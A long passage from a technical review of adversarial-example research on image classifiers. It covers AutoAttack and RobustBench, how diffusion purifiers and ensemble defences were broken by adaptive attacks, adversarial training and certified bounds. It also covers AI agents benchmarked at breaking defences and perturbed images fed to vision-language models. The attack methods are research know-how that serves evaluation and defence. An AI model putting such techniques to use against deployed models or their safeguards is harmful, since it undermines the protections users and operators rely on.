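| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
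| Max-Mahalanobis loss (Pang) | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Atzmon | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Wang and Zhang | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |

Each of the four attacks does badly on at least one of these networks. On k-winners-take-all, FAB found no adversarial examples, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on ordinary images. On Atzmon and others' network, nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

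Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. It found lower accuracy than claimed for all but one, where its figure was 0.03 points higher than that from an attack that needed much more computation. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. They also tested nine randomised models, averaging APGD's gradients over 20 draws, and found lower accuracy than claimed for all nine, by more than 10 points for seven. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network lost only three points, so several defences with higher claimed accuracy were less robust than it.

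### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used AutoAttack to build a public leaderboard. An earlier website, robust-ml, collected robustness claims and relied on volunteers to test them, but too few did. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every submission itself. To save time, each attack in AutoAttack runs only on images where the previous ones failed. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

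The leaderboard accepts only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- They generally have non-zero input gradients.
- They give the same output whenever they receive the same input.
- They don't run an optimisation loop while classifying.

These rules largely exclude the techniques that cause the three types of obfuscated gradients. Croce and colleagues accept that this biases the leaderboard, and say they will relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded models. A defence's absence from RobustBench is therefore not evidence against it, though it does leave the designers without a comparable score to cite.

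AutoAttack also flags results that may be unreliable. The RobustBench maintainers then try adaptive attacks and invite others to do so. If any attack reduces accuracy more than AutoAttack does, the lower figure appears in a separate column as the best known robust accuracy. For the top three CIFAR-10 networks in the RobustBench paper, the two columns differed by at most 0.06 percentage points.

### Can a fixed test be enough?

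Tramèr and colleagues objected that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Designers who know that reviewers will run AutoAttack may tune a defence to it, even unintentionally, by discarding versions that score badly. AutoAttack also cannot test most detectors directly, because it does not try to avoid rejection.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* notes that AutoAttack had been tested on four of the thirteen defences it studied and had only partly broken two of them. The clearest case is k-winners-take-all with adversarial training, where AutoAttack left 18.50% accuracy and the attack designed for that defence left 0.16%. On the adversarially trained version of ME-Net, however, Croce and Hein reported that AutoAttack left 26.3%, compared with 32% for the hand-designed attack, although the two groups may have tested different copies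 of the model.

Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. The evidence supports that narrower claim, since AutoAttack would have corrected nearly every figure they checked. A low AutoAttack score is enough to show that a defence is weak, but a designer whose defence scores high still has to look for an adaptive attack. RobustBench includes its second column for the same reason.

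*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raised a different complaint, that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong, after finding that simple detectors catch nearly all of its perturbations at 8/255. Detectability matters when an attacker has to get past a detector, but robust accuracy measures whether adversarial examples exist within the budget. AutoAttack also made no attempt to evade the detectors, and the Carlini–Wagner tests of ten detectors showed that catching such an attack proves little.

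*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) also automates the choice of attacks by searching for effective combinations of AutoAttack's components. This may produce a stronger test, but a designer can tune a defence to any fixed combination.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Researchers continue to propose new defences that adaptive attacks then break, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). AutoAttack still exposes ordinary gradient masking, as the 2026 tests of the A3 module showed.

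Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reviewed nine sources on robustness testing and described the reliability of fixed attack suites as contested. Part of the dispute arises because studies use different threat models. Some critical studies test networks against many kinds of attack, but a network's failure against a rotation or a perturbation measured in a different norm does not make its AutoAttack score wrong for the stated budget.

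Li and others reported in 2025 that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients with certain batch sizes, learning rates and other settings. A network may therefore lack useful gradients even if its training method has a good record. Guo and others found that one term of an attack's loss can have a much larger gradient than another and pull the attack in a poor direction. Their remedy, the Margin Decomposition attack, beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. That count doesn't measure how much better the attack is, and the small gaps at the top of RobustBench suggest that the improvement may be slight on well-trained networks.

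Language models may eventually make the dispute over automation less important, because an AI agent could read a defence's code and design an attack for it. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and others that tested this. The best agent broke 75% of defences written as simplified exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the defences in research code. AI agents have become much better at programming since then, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do.

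## Diffusion purification and other recent defences with misleading gradients

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN tried to clean images with a generative model, but both lost accuracy in the 2018 re-tests. Later defences applied the same idea with diffusion models, which generate much better images. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed DiffPure, which can protect an existing classifier without retraining it.

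A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise from images a little at a time. DiffPure uses it in three steps:

1. Add random noise to the input image.
2. Remove the noise in many small steps with the diffusion model.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary network.

Step 1 computes √α·x + √(1 − α)·n, where n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and α falls from 1 towards 0 as more noise is added. The CIFAR-10 setting gives about 0.95x + 0.32n. Diffusion models normally scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, where a budget of 8/255 becomes 0.063, so the standard deviation of the added noise is about five times the largest permitted change to a pixel.

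Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never moves the distributions of clean and adversarial images further apart. The proof doesn't determine how much difference remains at the chosen noise level, and adding more noise also erases the object in the picture.

Nie and colleagues measured 70.64% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack at 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra training data, had 65.24%. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure reached 41% to 44% with three different classifiers. A version that denoised without randomness was slightly more accurate on ordinary images but had only 39.86% accuracy under attack. Nie and colleagues took this as evidence that randomness strengthens the defence, but randomness could also have weakened their attack.

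### Differentiating through the denoising steps

Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which stores only the final image. It runs the denoising equation backwards to reconstruct the earlier images and computes the gradient along the way. To handle the randomness, they used EOT, averaging gradients over 20 draws.

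The adjoint method is exact for infinitely small steps, but not for the finite steps used in practice. Suppose one step turns a value x into x − 0.1x². From x = 1 it gives 0.9, and the true slope is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Running the equation backwards from 0.9 gives 0.9 + 0.081 = 0.981 instead of 1, and a slope of 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. This 2.5% error in the slope is small, but such errors can compound over dozens of steps through a neural network.

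Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a surrogate instead. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and backpropagation through this shorter process fits in memory. The gradient is still approximate, but the surrogate resembles the real purifier far more than the identity function does. They tested DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255:

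| Attack | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Stand-in for the purifier | 81.45% |
| PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Surrogate | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | Surrogate | 46.84% |

GDMP, a related purifier that steers each denoising step back towards the input image, had an accuracy of 75.59% under BPDA but 24.06% with the surrogate.

BPDA had defeated PixelDefend, but it was the weakest attack here. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers an explanation. The identity function approximates JPEG compression and simple blurring well because they leave a clean image nearly unchanged, whereas diffusion purifiers markedly change even clean images.

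AutoAttack also did much worse than PGD with EOT. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes this to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness. AutoAttack has a version for randomised models, but Nie and colleagues had found it less effective than the standard version in some cases, according to *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024). Anyone who relied on AutoAttack, the usual benchmark, would therefore have overestimated DiffPure's robustness by at least 17 points.

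### Errors in the exact gradients

Later evaluators turned to checkpointing, which stores the image after each denoising step and recomputes everything else during the backward pass. This takes longer but gives the exact gradient if the code is right. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, reported problems in all earlier implementations, including these:

- Evaluators averaged over too few random draws, because their software processed the draws one at a time.
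- Rounding gave the forward and backward passes slightly different time steps.
- Some code did not reuse the same noise on the backward pass. This hardly affects DiffPure but can mislead attacks on guided purifiers.
- Guided purifiers consult the original image at every step, which creates extra paths from the input to the output. The code left these out of the gradient.

Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients, purified each finished adversarial example once, and measured DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 48.05%. An earlier study by Liu and others had reported 62.11%. The new figure is no lower than Lee and Kim's, but Kassis and colleagues used only 10 attack steps to Lee and Kim's 200.

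They then changed what counts as a success. Because DiffPure is random, the same image can get a different label each time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, had argued that evaluating each image with a single run understates the risk from an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly. If each run has a 20% chance of error, ten independent runs are all right only 11% of the time, but a majority of them would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

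Kassis and colleagues reported both measures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Under "worst of ten", an image counts as correct only if all ten runs classify it correctly.

| Gradient | DiffPure, worst of ten | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, worst of ten | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| Full gradient, as Wang and colleagues computed it | 36.91% | – | 31.05% | – |
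| Full gradient, corrected | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.8% |

The first two rows show an anomaly like the 2018 warning signs. BPDA, which ignores the purifier's gradient, was more effective than an attack that supposedly used the full gradient. The comparison isn't exact, since Wang and colleagues ran PGD and the other rows use AutoAttack, but the result fits the claim that the full-gradient attack's gradients contained errors.

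The worst-of-ten rule is harsh because a single wrong answer counts as a failure. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked random resizing in 2018, they counted an image as misclassified only if all ten answers were wrong. Worst of ten suits a spam filter, where a sender can keep trying, but a majority vote is a fairer measure of the defence. By majority vote, DiffPure keeps some robustness, though far less than Nie and colleagues reported. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 30% to 33%.

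Kassis and colleagues also brought majority-vote accuracy down to between 0% and 3% with an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. The attack limits LPIPS, a measure of visible difference, instead of any norm, so it does not refute a claim about ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. It does count against one of DiffPure's selling points, that purification protects against attacks of every kind. *TARO* (2026) confirmed that the accuracy of a version of DiffPure falls to 0.0% under this attack, and proposed a new purifier that held up much better in its designers' own tests.

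MimicDiffusion is the clearest repeat of the obfuscated-gradients problem identified in 2018. It starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising, and its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software does not do by default. The original attack omitted these derivatives and had no meaningful gradient to follow. When Kassis and colleagues included them, accuracy fell to 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 runs, and to 2.73% when every run had to be correct.

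### An ensemble with interpretable perturbations

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes a defence partly inspired by small movements of the human eye. The network receives four versions of each image together, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. Extra classifiers predict the label from several intermediate layers, because an attack that fools the final layer often leaves the predictions from earlier layers correct.

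A method called CrossMax combines these predictions. Suppose three layers give these logits for "dog" and "cat", and an attacker has fooled only the third:

| | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 20 |

Averaging gives 3 for "dog" and 7.7 for "cat", so one badly fooled layer decides the result. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit, which leaves (0, −4), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts the highest score in each column, which is 0 for both, and takes each column's median (some versions take the k-th highest score instead). "Dog" wins, 0 to −2. The "cat" score depends only on layer 2, so its gradient gives an attacker no information about the other two layers, and a small change to the image can switch which layer matters. The k-winners-take-all defence hid information from attackers in a similar way.

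Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, without adversarial training. Adding some adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%. As further evidence, they showed that attacks on the network produced recognisable features of the target class.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked the original attack. They retrained the network's last layer so that every input was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack on the modified network. A sound attack should always succeed in this test, but this one succeeded only 60% of the time. Unlike the five warning signs, the test has a correct result that is known in advance, so it can expose an obstacle that weakens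 every attack equally.

They then trained the defence with its public code and built up their own attack in stages, testing it on 100 images from each collection:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy that averages the logits | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
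| With more random draws and a logit-based loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest gain on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while computing the perturbation. None of these techniques was new. The re-test did not cover the versions with the highest claimed accuracies, because they were not public, but its results leave little reason to trust those figures. They also show that a network with recognisable perturbations is not necessarily robust, even though many robust networks have them.

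In response, Fort found a serious error in the first version of the re-test. The re-test ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's perturbation limit from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image, so the perturbations reached ten times the permitted size. Zhang and colleagues corrected the mistake. Their new attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original data.

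### Masking that comes from training

Gradients can also mislead when no component of a network breaks them. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong gradient masking in fully differentiable networks. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacked classifiers for marks on ballot papers, one small network showed one of the 2018 warning signs by keeping 16% accuracy under an iterated attack with an unlimited budget (255/255).

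TRADES, the variant of adversarial training that can mask gradients under some settings, minimises

loss(θ, x, y) + β·D(p(x), p(x + δ))

where D measures how much the perturbation changes the predicted probabilities, and β sets the weight of that term. According to Talluri, β is one of the settings that led to masking in the 2025 study by Li and others.

To detect masking, Li and others used the first-order stationarity condition (FOSC), which measures whether an attack has converged. If g is the input gradient at x + δ, then for an ℓ∞ budget

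FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − δ·g

This is how much further the loss could rise within the budget if it were linear. For the toy classifier, with minus the score as the loss, g is (−2, 1, −3, 2). At ε = 0.06, the FOSC is 0.48 before the attack and 0 at FGSM's perturbation, where no further gain is possible. A high value at the end of a PGD run means that the attack has not converged, so its success rate is a poor guide to robustness. But a low value doesn't show that a network is robust. If the gradient is exactly zero, as it was for distilled networks, the FOSC is also zero even though PGD never left its starting point.

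Li and others proposed adding Gaussian noise to the images as a remedy. Talluri's testing software uses the FOSC as part of a quick first check. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did have masked gradients, but this figure doesn't measure how many networks with masked gradients the check missed.

### AI agents as attackers

Re-tests take expert time, and most defences are never re-tested. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) therefore measured whether AI agents could break defences unaided. They started from 612,495 papers and found only 46 with suitable defences and code they could run. These gave 51 implementations, and they added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and must return perturbed images within a stated budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its original level,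 a more lenient standard than in most human re-tests.

The agent had to run the defence, make it differentiable, try FGSM and then extend the attack to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research implementations running and made 22 differentiable. FGSM worked on 13, and PGD broke 11. Half of its 40 failures were therefore ordinary programming problems in getting the code to run. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library.

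Obfuscated gradients stopped the agents too. In one case, the agent made up a gradient for a non-differentiable component by using the sum of the input pixels, which was useless for finding adversarial examples. When a gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, the agent never found a fix, although the 2018 remedies were widely published. Giving the agent the paper describing how a defence had been broken did not help much.

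In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations and 79% of the exercises. Several agents together broke 37% of the implementations and 87% of the exercises. These scores date from mid-2025, so they too probably understate what current agents can do.

### Are the problems getting harder?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that progress has been slow even on "toy" problems such as small image perturbations, often because of careless evaluation. They think the move to language models has made matters worse, because the problems there are harder and less clearly defined. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defences for language models have also failed adaptive tests.

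The image cases support the complaint about evaluation, since each of three rounds of re-testing DiffPure found fault with the gradients used before. They also show the value of a clearly defined problem. Fort could prove that the first attack on his defence was invalid because the budget was an exact number and anyone could measure the perturbations against it. Robustness is already less clearly defined for randomised defences. DiffPure's robust accuracy, for example, is 17% or 39% depending on how the evaluator counts repeated runs.

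## Adversarial training since 2018: scores, costs, certified bounds and practical relevance

Mądry and colleagues' PGD training held up when it was re-tested in 2018 and 2020. Nearly every leading network since then has been trained with a version of it that uses a different loss, more images and more computation. These changes have raised robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 to about 74%.

### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

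*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the current leading model on RobustBench. The table shows the main steps that led to it, as RobustBench listed them in April 2026. All the networks are WideResNets, named by depth and then width. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced.

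| Year | Training | Added images | Network | No attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training | None | 34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | None | 34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | With unlabelled photographs | 500,000 | 28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | The same, with a larger network | 500,000 | 70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | With generated images | 50 million | 70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
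| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

TRADES divides errors under attack into images that are misclassified even without a perturbation and images that are classified correctly but lie within ε of the decision boundary. The ordinary loss in its formula covers the first group, and β·D, which penalises changes in the predicted probabilities, covers the second. If there are two classes and a network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on an image and 0.6 after the worst perturbation, its ordinary loss is 0.11 and D is 0.23. A second network gives 0.7 in both cases, so its ordinary loss is 0.36 and D is 0. With β = 1, the first network has the lower total (0.33 against 0.36). With β = 5, a common setting, its total rises to 1.24, while the second network's stays at 0.36.

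On a network of the same size, TRADES scores nine points higher than the original PGD training, but the new loss may not be the reason. In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter described robust overfitting, in which accuracy on perturbed test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls, even while accuracy on perturbed training images keeps rising. They stopped ordinary PGD training near the peak and reached 53.42%, slightly more than TRADES, although their network was twice as wide.

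Extra images made a larger difference than the loss function. In 2020, Gowal et al. trained a WideResNet-70-16 that reached 65.87% robust accuracy with 500,000 added photographs and 57.14% without them, a difference of almost nine points. With the same photographs, the smaller WideResNet-28-10 reached 62.76%, about three points less than the larger network.

Later work replaced the photographs with images generated by diffusion models. A diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can generate millions more. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of generated images while keeping the network and training length fixed. Their vision transformer's accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85% with real images alone, 73.77% with 90% generated images and 73.56% with only generated images.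 The generator adds no photographs of new objects, so it probably helps by preventing overfitting.

Wu and colleagues also reported the highest AutoAttack score for an ordinary adversarially trained network, 74.97%, which was not on the April 2026 leaderboard. Their advantage over WideResNets comes more from longer training than from the change of architecture. After 2,000 passes through the data, their smaller transformer beat a WideResNet-70-16 by only 0.6 points, and their larger one reached 72.17%. Training the larger one for another 8,000 passes added the remaining 2.8 points. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses the diffusion model's internal features as an additional training signal, and reports gains in both ordinary and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

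One leaderboard entry adds an operator called MeanSparse to Bartoldson and colleagues' network. It has a higher AutoAttack score than the original network, 75.28%, but ranks below it. MeanSparse replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, so it is flat there and blocks the gradient, much like the rounding preprocessor in the toy example. An attack with BPDA reduced accuracy to 73.10%, below the original network's 73.71%. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, MeanSparse also appeared to raise robust accuracy, from 42.66% to 44.78%, but BPDA reduced it to 42.25%.

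This matters for ImageNet, where a MeanSparse network also holds the record. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives its accuracy as 78.80% without an attack and 62.12% under AutoAttack at 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports a safer figure of 60.1% under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L, which has the same accuracy without an attack. That network's accuracy under 100-step PGD is 61.7%, so AutoAttack finds few adversarial examples for it that PGD misses.

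### How far scaling could go

To predict the effect of still more data and computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They used seven generator settings of different quality and fitted a formula to the resulting losses:

loss = A/W^a + B/M^b + E

W is the number of weights, M is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants to fit. Higher-quality generated images lower B and E. The loss never falls below E, however large W and M become.

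The best way to use extra computation also depends on image quality. The trends fitted by Bartoldson and colleagues imply that, with 100 times more computation and their worst image generator, it is best to use a network about 29 times larger and 3.5 times as many images. With one of their best generators, it is best to use a network about 13 times larger and about 7 times as many images. Earlier record-holders had not used the best balance of network size and number of images, and Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less training computation.

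Their formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their record network took a little over 10²¹. The prediction therefore extends the trend across nine orders of magnitude from a single family of networks, and a better architecture or training method could change it. It is stronger evidence that the current approach is inefficient than that robust accuracy cannot rise much above 90%.

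They then asked people to classify images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. From this small study they estimated that people would also score about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the perturbed images no longer fit their original labels. In one example, people no longer agreed that a perturbed picture showed a horse. The network misclassifies about 26% of images under attack, so if the estimate is right, about two-fifths of those errors may be on images whose labels have become doubtful.

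AutoAttack followed the network's gradients, and nobody can compute a person's, so the human figure isn't a worst case. The figure still undermines the usual description of 8/255 perturbations as imperceptible. On a 32 × 32 image, an attack on a robust network can change what people see, and Bartoldson and colleagues want future benchmarks to exclude such images.

### What robustness costs

With a ten-step attack on every training batch, each update takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training, not counting the larger networks and extra images. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unmodified images. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. When the two architectures were identical, the robust networks at the ℓ∞ budgets were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

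The average losses grow to 12.0, 29.5 and 17.9 points when the comparison is with the best ordinary network of any design, but these figures overstate the accuracy lost to robustness. CoCa, which holds the ImageNet record of 91.0%, was trained on billions of other images. The loss may be small for the best CIFAR-10 networks, since the leader's 93.68% is only about one point below the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on the leaderboard. However, the comparison lacks an ordinary network of the leader's size trained on the same 300 million generated images, which might be more accurate than either.

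Tsipras and others argued in 2019 that robustness unavoidably involves some loss of ordinary accuracy. In a version of their example, the label is +1 or −1, and one input value equals the label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 other values is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0.03 times the label. One noisy value is nearly useless, but the average of all of them has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can move every centre from 0.03 to −0.03, after which the average is almost always wrong. The attacker can't turn the first value from +1 into −1, so a robust classifier has to rely on that value, which limits its accuracy to 95%. Tsipras and others proved that on such data a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

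The proof applies to real images only if they have this structure. Yang and others replied in 2020 that CIFAR-10 images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in the ℓ∞ norm, more than six times the usual budget. Some classifier could therefore label all of them correctly and robustly, and the difficulty is learning it from limited data. Wu and colleagues' experiment supports this, since generated images raised both their transformer's robust accuracy and its ordinary accuracy, the latter from 77.16% to 94.40%. They also found that lowering ordinary accuracy can fail to improve robustness. Raising β in TRADES from 2 to 6 cut ordinary accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, and AutoAttack accuracy also fell, from 71.22% to 70.69%.

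In 2022, Pang and others blamed the definition of robustness. If a perturbation within the budget changes what the picture shows, a network that must give both pictures the same answer will get one wrong. The doubtful labels in Bartoldson and colleagues' study are examples of this.

Robustness to one norm also transfers poorly to others. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets no pixel value change by more than 0.031, whereas an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets a single value change by 0.5, far more than in the network's training. The sparse attacks described earlier, which made large changes to 20 pixels, reduced an ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy to below 10%. Talluri cites a 2023 benchmark by Dai and others that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Under the worst attack for each model, accuracy was below random guessing. That result depends on the strengths included, because a strong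 enough perturbation defeats any classifier, but it shows that a score for one norm is a poor guide to robustness against other attacks.

### Certified bounds

Every score so far is an upper bound on robust accuracy that a better attack could lower. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size, called its radius, changes the network's answer for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as the budget, so it is a lower bound on robust accuracy. One network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a certified accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. The tradeoff is an ordinary accuracy of only 44.73%.

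Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that exactly checking a ReLU network's robustness to every perturbation is NP-complete, so the computation time can grow extremely fast with the network's size. Faster methods compute a conservative bound and often fail to certify images that are robust.

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019 into a practical method with a tight guarantee, avoids analysing the network at all. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of that answer under the noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

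R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

The formula holds for any base classifier because the noise smooths out sudden changes. When the image moves by an ℓ2 distance of d, Φ⁻¹(p) for each class changes by at most d/σ. The top class's value can fall while the runner-up's rises, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2d/σ. Dividing the original gap by 2/σ gives R.

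With σ = 0.1, the noise gives the toy classifier's score of 0.4 a standard deviation of 0.1 × √18 ≈ 0.424, so the score stays positive with probability Φ(0.4/0.424) ≈ 0.827. The other class has a probability of 0.173, and R = 0.05 × (0.943 + 0.943) ≈ 0.094, which equals the distance to the boundary that DeepFool's formula gave. Smoothing certifies the full distance for a two-class linear classifier, but generally less for a neural network.

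For a real network, p_A is unknown and has to be estimated from samples. If 827 of 1,000 noisy copies get the winning answer, p_A is above about 0.787 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of only 0.08. The same proportion of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of 0.093. A certificate therefore has a small, chosen probability of being wrong, and lowering it requires more copies. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. More noise raises that limit but makes the image harder to classify.

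Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini and others raised this to 71% by removing the added noise with a diffusion model before classification. Their method closely resembles DiffPure, but its accuracy figure rests on a proof rather than on failed attacks. The certified radius is small, though. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, a perturbation of length 0.5 changes each value by about a third of one 8-bit step, while the ImageNet leaderboard allows changes of up to four steps.

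An alternative is to build a network whose scores provably can't change faster than a known rate, its Lipschitz constant L. If the highest score exceeds the next by m, the certified ℓ2 radius is m/(L√2). Computing this radius takes only one run of the network and no sampling. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a lead of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image but lost it within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24. Generated images can also add up to eight points of certified accuracy. However, attention layers have no fixed Lipschitz constant, and nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

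A proof also protects a model only if the program that applies it is correct. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and others, who found exploitable errors in the code of one certifier. The certifier reported that a model was robust on 98.42% of MNIST digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. Another common error is to estimate L with a method that approaches the true value from below. If the calculation stops early, the estimate is too small and every certificate is too large.

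### Do real attackers use small perturbations?

Gilmer and others looked in 2018 for real attackers who would have to start from a given image and change it imperceptibly, and found few convincing cases. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down, and a spammer can design a new picture from scratch. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese and others examined phishing pages that a commercial image-based detector had trouble classifying. The pages used simple tricks, such as altered or blurred logos, and showed no sign of gradient-based optimisation. Apruzzese and others want researchers to model what an attack costs and what the attacker gains.

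Their evidence supports claims about current priorities more than claims about what attackers could do. Criminals have no reason to compute gradients while blurring a logo works, but they might start if defenders blocked the simpler tricks. Investigators may also miss perturbations designed to be hard to see.

The usual reply, which Carlini and colleagues also gave in their 2019 guidelines, is that norm budgets are artificial but serve as a minimum test. RobustBench adds other reasons to study norm-bounded robustness, including better transfer to new tasks, more interpretable networks and some protection against unseen perturbations. It also cites security research on ad blockers and copyright detectors, where attackers do have to preserve the content, since an unreadable advertisement earns nothing. Even so, a leaderboard score can't replace a threat model for a particular application.

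### Perturbed images and vision-language models

Small perturbations to the images given to models that take both images and text may let an attacker control what the model writes, not only a class label. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran untargeted PGD on the images given to two open models and left the questions unchanged. The table shows accuracy on 500 questions about photographs.

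| ℓ∞ budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

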